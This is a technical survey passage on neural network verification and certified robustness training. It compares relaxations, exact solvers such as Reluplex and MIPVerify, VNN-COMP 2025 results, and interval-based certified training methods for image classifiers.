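The claim about 1.5 is false and the claim about 2.2 is true, but neither relaxation can be used to distinguish them, because both bounds lie above both thresholds. More computing time would not help, since 2.41 and 3 are already the exact answers to the relaxed problems.

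The search looks better here only because the network has two ReLUs. Suppose we take 100 copies of the network, each with its own two inputs, and add up their outputs. The largest total is 200, the semidefinite bound is about 241 and the LP bound is 300. The semidefinite relaxation proves in one step that the total never exceeds 250. A search that splits on ReLUs and bounds each branch with the LP relaxation has to bring the bound down from 300 to 250. Dividing one copy into three cases lowers the bound by 1, so the search has to divide 50 copies, one inside another. That makes 3^50 branches, or about 7 × 10^23. For the claim that the total never exceeds 220, the semidefinite relaxation fails and the search needs 3^80 branches. It would finish eventually, but no computer could run it. (A solver that noticed the copies were independent could check just one, but trained networks rarely come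 apart so neatly.)

### Exact distances on 72 hidden units

The small experiment whose error rates Carlini's group sent to Raghunathan's directly connected the two groups' work. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, a later version of *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) describe how they used Reluplex to measure attacks and defences.

Their classifier had three layers of 24 units, about 20,000 weights and an accuracy of 97%. They also trained a second copy against PGD attacks, following Madry's method. They picked ten digit images arbitrarily and tried to make each network misread each image as each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 searches per network.

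Each search began with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. The attack gave a distance at which an adversarial example existed. Reluplex then checked for one within half that distance. If it found one, the upper limit came down; otherwise, the lower limit went up. The search stopped when the limits were within 0.001 of each other. From a typical starting distance of 0.042, the search takes about six solver calls.

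Distance was measured in two ways, by the largest change to any pixel and by the total change over all pixels. Reluplex could not handle absolute values directly, so |x| was written as ReLU(2x) − x. This took one extra ReLU per pixel, adding 784 to a network that had only 72.

| Network | Distance measure | Searches finished, of 90 | Average distance, attack | Average distance, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
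| Ordinary | largest change | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Trained against PGD | largest change | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary | total change | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Trained against PGD | total change | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

The averages cover only the searches that finished. Carlini and colleagues give no running times, but nearly half of their 360 searches timed out, even though the network had less than a quarter as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network. Much of the added difficulty probably comes from the number of inputs, which is 784 for an image and five for an ACAS Xu network.

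The figures sent to Raghunathan's group, which show four of the ten images misclassified before any attack, probably describe the copy trained against PGD, which the group calls a small variant of Madry's network. A classifier with 97% accuracy would misclassify four or more of ten arbitrary images only about once in 7,000 tries. If the figures do describe that copy, the high error rate shows how poorly adversarial training works on a very small network and isn't typical of the ordinary network in the study.

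Under the largest-change measure, the attack's examples were on average about 12% further away than the exact nearest ones. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for using such attacks in training. In many cases, however, the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. Starting slightly towards the exact solution fixed this, but starting from random nearby points did not help much.

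Carlini and colleagues also measured how well adversarial training worked as a defence. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, it raised the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165. The abstract correctly gives this as a factor of 4.2, but the paper elsewhere calls it an improvement of 423%, which would be a factor of 5.2. In 7 of the 35 cases the distance fell, by an average of 12.8%. Because the solver had proved the distances, Carlini and colleagues could conclude that the defence made these examples harder on average to attack by any method, including future ones. A PGD test or a loose certificate could not have justified that conclusion.

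However, the proof covers 35 combinations of image and target on one small network. Carlini and colleagues argued that such results still matter. They wrote that certified defences worked only on small networks and small data sets, whereas their method could examine any defence, including those used on large networks. They argued that a defence that fails on a large problem would probably fail on a small one too, where the solver would reveal the failure. This makes the method a reasonable way to reject bad defences, but it gives weaker support for good ones, because a defence may work on digits and fail on photographs.

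*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, called Reluplex the first serious method for calculating a classifier's exact robustness, but said it was too slow for large networks.

### Splitting cases and bounding each one

Branch and bound is a general method from optimisation that combines search with relaxation. It computes an upper bound for the whole region. If the bound is too high to prove the claim, it splits the problem into parts and bounds each part. It drops any part whose bound is low enough and splits the others again.

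Here is how it proves that the output of the two-input network never exceeds 2.2, using the LP relaxation for the bounds:

1. For the whole region, the bound is 3, which is too high.
2. Split on the first ReLU. If it is inactive, only the second unit contributes, and its output is at most 2, so this part is finished. If it is active, z1 equals x1 + x2 and the relaxation still allows z2 up to (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. The bound is still 3, at the input (1, 1), where the relaxation allows z2 to be 1 although it is really 0.
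3. Split the active part on the second ReLU. If both are active, the output is 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only the first is active, the output is x1 + x2, which is also at most 2. Both parts are finished.

The proof has three finished parts instead of the four cases in the first section's table because the bound handled two cases at once. On larger networks, most of the saving comes from bounds that close a branch early, removing every combination below it.

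The method can also split the input region. Suppose it repeatedly halves the range of x1, each time dividing the part with the highest bound, which is the one nearest to 1. The bound for the whole region then falls from 3 to 2.67, 2.4, 2.22 and 2.12, which proves the claim with five parts. More halving brings the bound closer to 2 but never all the way, because some part always contains inputs on both sides of a ReLU's switching point, whereas splitting on ReLUs gives exactly 2.

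Branch and bound also gives a valid bound when it runs out of time. The highest bound among the unfinished parts holds for the whole region and is no worse than the bound the search began with. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, because it settles only some of the queries. With a longer limit it settles more of them, whereas extra time doesn't improve the bound from a relaxation that has already been solved fully.

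### An exact solver with the LP relaxation inside

MIPVerify, Tjeng's solver, applies this method to much larger networks than Reluplex had handled. For a ReLU whose input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires the output y to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

If a is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints are exactly the LP relaxation, including its straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The optimisation software solves this relaxation first, then splits by setting some a to 0 or 1. Each branch is a linear program that keeps the relaxation for the ReLUs whose a is not yet fixed.

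The values of l and u strongly affect solving time. Suppose a unit's input lies between −0.25 and 2, but the encoding uses one constant, 2, for the size of both limits. At an input of 0, the relaxed constraints then allow an output of 1, compared with 0.22 under the real limits. On a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues measured an average time per image of 3.5 seconds with the real limits and 4,598 seconds with a common constant. A very large constant was also one possible cause of Gurobi's timeouts in the Reluplex comparison.

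Computing good limits also takes time, so MIPVerify starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs for tighter limits only when interval arithmetic cannot determine a unit's sign. This cut the average time by more than half. The solver also computes limits only for the small neighbourhood of the image, and it drops any class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score.

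| Classifier | ReLUs | ReLUs that can switch, on average | Seconds per image | Errors found | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one layer, trained against the slope bound | 500 | 298 | 312 | 14.36% | 30.81% |
| Digits, convolutional, trained against PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 136 | 4.21% | 7.21% |
| Digits, convolutional, trained against the LP bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 4.38% | 4.38% |
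| Digits, larger, trained against the LP bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 | 2.73% | 2.74% |
| Photographs, trained against the LP bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 | 77.29% | 77.60% |

The digit classifiers were tested at a radius of 0.1 and the photograph classifier at 8/255. "Errors found" counts images that the network misclassifies with or without an attack. The solver had a limit of 20 minutes per image.

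The smallest network took the longest to verify. The solver only has to split on ReLUs that can switch, so the total number of units is a poor guide to difficulty. On the 4,804-unit network trained against the LP bound, it settled more than 95% of the images without splitting. On the network trained against the slope bound, it could not rule out any wrong class in advance for a typical image. It explored about 4,600 branches on average, far fewer than the 2^298 possible combinations, but left one image in six unsettled.

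The solver left only 0.31% of the images unsettled for the photograph classifier, a much larger network than any Reluplex had handled. This result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because the network misclassifies 73% of the images before any attack, and those images need no proof.

Tjeng and colleagues also report that MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the nearest adversarial example. They took the Reluplex times from another group's paper and tested networks with only 20 units per layer, so the exact ratio means little, but a difference in hardware is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The optimisation software also contributed to the gap. With GLPK, the free package that Reluplex had used, MIPVerify timed out on almost 4% of images for a classifier on which it had no timeouts with Gurobi.

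The solver also showed how much an attack can miss. On a digit classifier at a radius of 0.4, PGD produced an error of 39.2%, but the exact figure was 49.0%. The network misclassified 26.1% of the images without an attack, so PGD missed about two in five of the images that a perfect attacker could have turned into errors. It failed most often when the nearest adversarial example was almost as far away as the radius allowed. This fits with what Carlini and colleagues found for a different attack. An attack that overshoots the nearest example by 12% will miss every example just inside the radius. Tjeng and colleagues warned that someone could exploit this by training a network so that as many of its adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the radius.

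Raghunathan and colleagues noted that their second relaxation beat this solver on the network trained against the slope bound, with a certified error of 20% compared with about 30%. That network was small, but many of its units could switch, and a relaxation that keeps the links between units helped more there than thousands of splits with one that drops them. The search did better on the convolutional network trained against PGD, which was large but had mostly fixed units. The standard semidefinite software could not run on that network.

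The two methods also complement each other on the first network. The solver found errors on 14.36% of the full test set, and the improved semidefinite method of 2020 certified an error of at most 14.8% on 500 images. Because the samples differ, these figures aren't strict lower and upper bounds on the same error, but the true error is probably close to 15%.

### What won the 2025 competition

The annual VNN-COMP shows which combination of search and relaxation works best across many kinds of network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results of that year's contest. Eight teams submitted tools, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The queries came in 25 sets called benchmarks. Sixteen were in the regular track because at least half of the teams had voted for them, and the other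 nine were in an extended track. Each team could choose from several rented computers of equal cost, some with a graphics card and some with more processor cores.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. The highest possible total in the regular track was therefore 1,600. A tool could reach it without solving every query, as long as no other tool did better on any benchmark.

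| Tool | Main method | Score | Queries settled | Answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with relaxed bounds | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 |
| PyRAT | sets of possible values with branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 |
| CORA | sets of possible values with splitting | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 |
| NNV | sets of possible values, refined in steps | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 |
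| nnenum | sets of possible values, refined in steps | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 |
| SobolBox | sampling and local search | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 |

None of the seven tools is Marabou or uses semidefinite methods, although the Marabou team contributed one of the benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools seem to be converging on the winner's approach, which computes linear bounds on graphics cards inside a branch-and-bound search.

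The winner extends CROWN, the straight-line method that Marabou also uses for its bounds. For a ReLU that can switch, the lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. The "α" in the tool's name stands for these slopes, which the tool adjusts by gradient steps to tighten the bound. For example, suppose the two-input network subtracts its second hidden unit from its first instead of adding them. The largest value of z1 − z2 is 2. The bound is 3 if the lower line for z2 has slope 1, and it is exactly 2 if the slope is 0. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, just as every choice of the adjustable numbers did in the semidefinite training method.

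The "β" stands for numbers that add the split's constraint to the bound. Suppose the output is x + ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. In the branch where the ReLU is inactive, the output is x, and a method that ignores the split would bound it by 1. But x is at most 0 in this branch, so −β·x is never negative for β ≥ 0, and x − β·x is still an upper bound on the output. With β = 1, this bound is 0, the true maximum in the branch. Adjusting these numbers takes only passes through the network, so a graphics card can work on many branches at once. For small networks, the tool can also use a mixed integer program like MIPVerify's.

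The time needed per branch is probably the main reason semidefinite methods are missing. If each of the roughly 4,600 branches that MIPVerify explored per image on the slope-trained network took 25 minutes, one image would take about 80 days. A tighter bound would need fewer branches, but the reduction would have to be enormous to save time overall.

NeuralSAT, which placed second, is closer to Reluplex. It is built like a modern SMT solver, with clause learning, but it uses relaxed bounds instead of exact arithmetic to check whether a combination of ReLU states is possible. The search strategy of formal verification is therefore still competitive, provided that a fast relaxation does most of the checking.

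ACAS Xu was one of the regular benchmarks, with Katz's ten properties. The organisers posed the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. Each tool had 116 seconds per query. In 2017, Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours for its 41 proofs of property 1, about a hundred times as long.

Another regular benchmark is based on the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. It consists of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, using components inspired by Katz and colleagues' construction. Half of the formulas can be satisfied, and the builders know which, so they can tell when a verifier's answer is wrong.

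Rounding errors affected the ranking. Some counterexamples violated the property on the computer that found them but not on the one that checked them. The organisers therefore scored everything twice, the second time also accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth. Under the second scoring, the winner reached the full 1,600 points, and nnenum and NNV changed places. SobolBox's answers counted as wrong rose from 55 to 437, because other tools had found such counterexamples where it had reported that none existed. SobolBox relies on sampling, and its developer describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound. NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT also gained between 2 and 19 wrong answers each. Some of these answers may have been right, since a property can hold by less than a millionth. Kaulen and colleagues name proofs for every UNSAT answer as a long-term goal.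 Marabou's proof mode provides them for the networks it supports.

### The present limits of size

The largest network in the 2025 contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, in the extended track. Its queries range from changing a single pixel, which leaves most units unable to switch, to changing all 150,528 input values, which can affect every unit, so the network's size alone doesn't indicate how hard they are. The regular track included networks with up to 3.8 million weights that classify photographs into 100 classes, and the proposers had already removed the images that plain CROWN could settle.

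Relusplitter, a benchmark tool from George Mason University, makes existing queries harder to verify by replacing units that can't switch with units that can, without changing the function the network computes. For example, if x always lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(x) equals x, and so does 2 + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x). The second version has two ReLUs that can switch. At x = 2, the LP relaxation allows it to output anything from 1.5 to 2.5, but allows the original unit to output only 2.

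Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are even harder to verify because they contain operations other than ReLUs. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the vision transformers in the extended track and deliberately made them shallow and narrow, with only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. They classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and the queries allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255.

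The contest's language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids the problem by verifying a much smaller network. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units decides from them whether, for example, a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each such sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings, passed them through the language model, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

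## Verifying a given network against training one that can be verified

In the verification contest, the networks are already trained, and entrants can only try to settle queries about them. Katz and his co-authors also worked with finished networks. When they found that one ACAS Xu network violated property 8, its developers planned to retrain it. A proof applies only to particular weights, so after retraining, the solver has to prove that network's other properties again.

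Raghunathan and colleagues expected arbitrary networks to stay hard to verify. They proposed training networks that are easy to verify, just as programmers write programs they can prove correct. Later experiments provide evidence on whether networks trained without regard to verification are hard to verify, and on how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained to be verifiable.

### Networks trained only against attacks

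Small digit classifiers are fairly easy to verify. At a radius of 0.1, MIPVerify left 3% of the test images undecided on a convolutional classifier trained against PGD, and the semidefinite solver of 2020 proved 87.8% of the images safe on another.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained a larger network against PGD, the seven-layer convolutional network usually used for tests in this field. They trained it on digits, on CIFAR-10 photographs and on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. They then gave MN-BaB, a complete verifier based on branch and bound, up to 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images in each set. It proved none of them safe, not even digits at a radius of 0.1. Ten images are a small sample, though. Even if a quarter of all images were provable, ten failures in a row would happen about once in 18 tries.

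*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design. One network in each pair was trained only against PGD, while the other was also trained for certification, by a method described below. The comparison used 500 images per set, with up to 600 seconds per image.

| Images and radius | Training | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Proved safe |
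|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD only | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | for certification | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD only | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | for certification | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD only | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | for certification | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | PGD only | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
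| | for certification | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

(The last column covers the 500 images and the others the whole test set, so a proved share can slightly exceed the share that survived the attacks.)

The CIFAR-10 results support Raghunathan's group. At 8/255, the attacks failed on more than 40% of the images, but the verifier could not prove any image safe. TinyImageNet is a partial exception, perhaps because fewer units can switch on or off within a radius of 1/255. Its 17.4% rate is also consistent with the earlier result, since at that rate verification would fail on ten images in a row about one time in seven.

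Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report the opposite for CIFAR-10: 94% certification at small perturbations after PGD training, and almost none after training with interval bounds. The 94% may count only selected images, because certifying that share of the whole test set would take a considerably better classifier than the seven-layer network of Mao and colleagues. After ordinary training, that network classifies only 91.27% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The poor result for interval training conflicts with the 35% to 56% that Mao and colleagues measured.

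Networks trained for certification are easy to verify. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds at 8/255, Mao and colleagues found that 35.48% of the images were still classified correctly under every attack and that MN-BaB proved 35.28% safe, leaving about 20 of 10,000 images undecided. They also found that certified networks have sparser activations and a less fragmented loss surface, which fits with the earlier observation that a solver's work depends on how many units can switch.

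### From semidefinite bounds to intervals

Most later methods train against a bound that is looser than either bound from 2017. It comes from interval arithmetic, which groups led by Matthew Mirman and Sven Gowal used directly to train networks in 2018. The method is now called interval bound propagation (IBP). Its training loss is the ordinary classification loss, computed with the correct class's score at the lowest value the intervals allow and every other class's score at the highest.

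Interval bound propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and it works at any depth. But the intervals widen from layer to layer, so training on them from the start is unstable. Gowal's group raised the radius of allowed input changes from zero over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the bound. In 2021 Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule, chiefly by choosing starting weights that keep the intervals from growing too fast.

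On digits at a radius of 0.1, Raghunathan's group got a certified error of 35% with its slope bound, and Wong and Kolter got 5.8% with their LP bound. Mao and colleagues reduced this to 1.7% by interval training of the seven-layer network. Some of that gain comes from the larger network, but the one-layer slope bound could not have been used to train such a network.

### Why a looser bound can train a better network

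For the two-input network, whose largest output is 2, intervals give a bound of 4, the LP relaxation 3 and the semidefinite relaxation 2.41. Researchers used CROWN-IBP, which replaces the intervals with CROWN's linear bounds for the final scores, to test whether tighter bounds also train better networks, as one would expect because they penalise fewer impossible attacks. Mao and colleagues tuned both interval training and CROWN-IBP and got mixed results.

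| Images and radius | Certified accuracy, intervals | Certified accuracy, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 93.80% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 57.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 32.59% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82% | 22.14% |

The tighter bound helped at the small radii and hurt at the largest one on photographs. Methods that use tighter bounds throughout the network have often done worse than plain intervals.

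One explanation is the shape of the loss surface. Mao and colleagues cite studies that found the losses from tighter relaxations to be less smooth, discontinuous and very sensitive to small changes in the weights. The two-input network can show such a discontinuity. When the output is z1 − z2, CROWN's bound is 2 or 3, depending on the slope of its lower line for z2. If the second unit has a bias b, then z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + b). A common rule chooses slope 1 if the unit's range extends further above 0 than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. The bound is about 2 when b is just below 0 and jumps to about 3 when b is just above 0, although the true maximum hardly changes. The gradient does not indicate this jump before it happens. The interval bound, in contrast, is 2 on both sides of 0.

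Another explanation concerns the networks that training produces. Mao and colleagues found in 2024 that interval training leads to networks on which interval bounds are tight, and that training with other relaxations does not. In the two-input network, x2 makes the interval bound on z1 + z2 too high. If training shrinks the weights on x2 to zero, the output becomes 2·ReLU(x1) and the interval bound is exactly 2. But when x1 is 0, the new network always outputs 0, while the original outputs |x2|. Losses like this probably account for part of the drop in accuracy in certified networks.

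Under either explanation, tightness is not undesirable in itself, and the obstacle seems to be gradient descent. De Palma cites work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and attempts to make such training easier.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

Since 2023, the leading methods have trained on a quantity between an attack's lower bound and the interval upper bound. SABR first runs a PGD attack, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the point the attack found. Suppose the attack on the two-input network finds (1, 0), where the output is 2. A box a tenth as wide as the full region, shifted to fit inside it, has x1 between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1. The interval upper bound on the output is then 2.2, much closer to the true maximum than 4.

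The result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. At (−0.5, 0), both units are inactive and the gradient is zero, so an attack that starts there does not move. Over a small box around that point, the result is 0, while the true maximum is 2. This is acceptable in training because the guarantee comes later, from a verifier that checks the whole region.

MTL-IBP, from 2024, is simpler still. Its loss is a weighted average of the PGD loss and the interval loss, and the best weight on the interval loss can be very small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried eight weights for the interval term on TinyImageNet, between 0.0005 and 0.05. As the weight fell, accuracy rose both with and without attacks. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

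AD-CERT and De Palma's CC-Dist add a teacher, a network of the same design already trained against PGD. In AD-CERT, the new network is trained to give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the original, while an interval term keeps the new network verifiable. CC-Dist instead matches the teacher's values in the layer before the class scores. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, over six training runs with the teacher and six without, adding the teacher in CC-Dist raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%.

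### The best results in 2025 and 2026

Melis and colleagues compared their results with the strongest published ones. The table shows the leading figures for digits and for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TAPS, the successor to SABR, uses intervals for the early layers and an attack for the rest. Its figures come from the benchmark of Mao and colleagues.

| Images and radius | Method | Verifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
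|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | AD-CERT | α,β-CROWN | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| | TAPS | MN-BaB | 99.16% | 98.52% |
| Digits, 0.3 | AD-CERT | α,β-CROWN | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| | TAPS | MN-BaB | 98.56% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | α,β-CROWN | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| | CC-Dist | OVAL | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| | SortNet | none needed | 54.84% | 40.39% |

On digits, training for a proof has worked as Raghunathan's group hoped. At a radius of 0.3, AD-CERT's certified error is 6%, whereas known attacks alone had caused 11% error on the network by Madry and colleagues that the group compared with its own in 2018.

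The lead among the ReLU methods is too small to mean much. On digits it is one image out of 10,000 in one comparison and three in the other. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.3 points, less than the uncertainty for CC-Dist, which averaged 35.05% plus or minus half a point over De Palma's six runs.

SortNet is an older method that does not use a ReLU network. Its design ensures that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so an image is safe whenever the correct class leads by more than twice the radius. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues had mentioned networks that are provably robust by construction, but they knew of no expressive family of them. Because SortNet leads by 4.5 points at 8/255, De Palma suspected that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at large radii. But at 2/255, SortNet certifies 56.94% and AD-CERT 65.08%.

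Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, doubt that the published figures measure progress well. Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and papers usually report only one setting. They instead ran 300 automated trials per method on each benchmark and kept every setting that no other beat on both measures. Older methods did much better than their reputation suggested. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over the best earlier results. At 8/255, plain interval training was among the best methods where clean accuracy mattered most, and progress since its introduction had been marginal.

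They also found that researchers commonly tune these settings on the test images. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracies in the table are therefore probably somewhat higher than they would be on new photographs.

### What the proof costs

At a radius of 8/255, the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 91.27% after ordinary training, 78.71% after PGD training in the tests by Mao and colleagues, and 53.69% after AD-CERT. PGD training thus lowers clean accuracy by about 13 points, and AD-CERT lowers it by another 25. The last two networks resist attacks about equally well, with 35.93% of the images surviving attacks on the PGD-trained network and 36.69% on the AD-CERT one. For the AD-CERT network, however, it can be proved that no attack within the radius can do much better. For digits at a radius of 0.3,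 the total loss in clean accuracy is 0.65 points.

Few people would use a classifier that gets nearly half of all unaltered photographs wrong, so for photographs the loss of accuracy is a serious objection to making provability a training goal. Another objection is that the developer has to choose the property and the radius before training, and a network trained for one choice may not be easy to verify for another. Buyers and regulators also have to judge networks that somebody else trained, and Raghunathan and colleagues designed their second relaxation for this case.

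The opposite policy, checking first and retraining after a failure, works only if the verifier can usually reach an answer. Reluplex did so in 166 of its 171 ACAS Xu cases. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, De Palma's verifier proved robustness for none of the images, and attacks found no counterexample for roughly 40% of them, so developers would have nothing to act on in those cases. Retraining on the counterexamples that were found would not help, because repeating that process is adversarial training, which already produced this network. Checking first is sound for a controller with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, but for image classifiers of this size, some attention to provability during training seems necessary to get any proof.

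### Cheap bounds first, exact search afterwards

Current practice combines the two approaches. AD-CERT and CC-Dist use intervals and attacks in training, then pass the finished network to a complete verifier. The machine learning group, together with Wong and Kolter, contributed the upper bound in the training objective. Their original reason for using it was that training on an attack's lower bound introduces bias, and this reason has held up only partly. In the TinyImageNet test, the attack term had at least 95% of the weight, and the small weight on the upper bound was enough to keep the network verifiable.

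The exhaustive search over ReLU states comes from formal verification and provides the guarantee that the training loss no longer gives. Intervals have replaced the semidefinite bound and fast linear bounds have replaced simplex, so neither group's own algorithm is still part of the recipe. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, extra constraints that remove some of the solutions a relaxation wrongly allows.

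Verifiers may need less search time than researchers usually allow. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100. The best settings stayed the same, while the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify rather than searching longer to prove a few more images safe.
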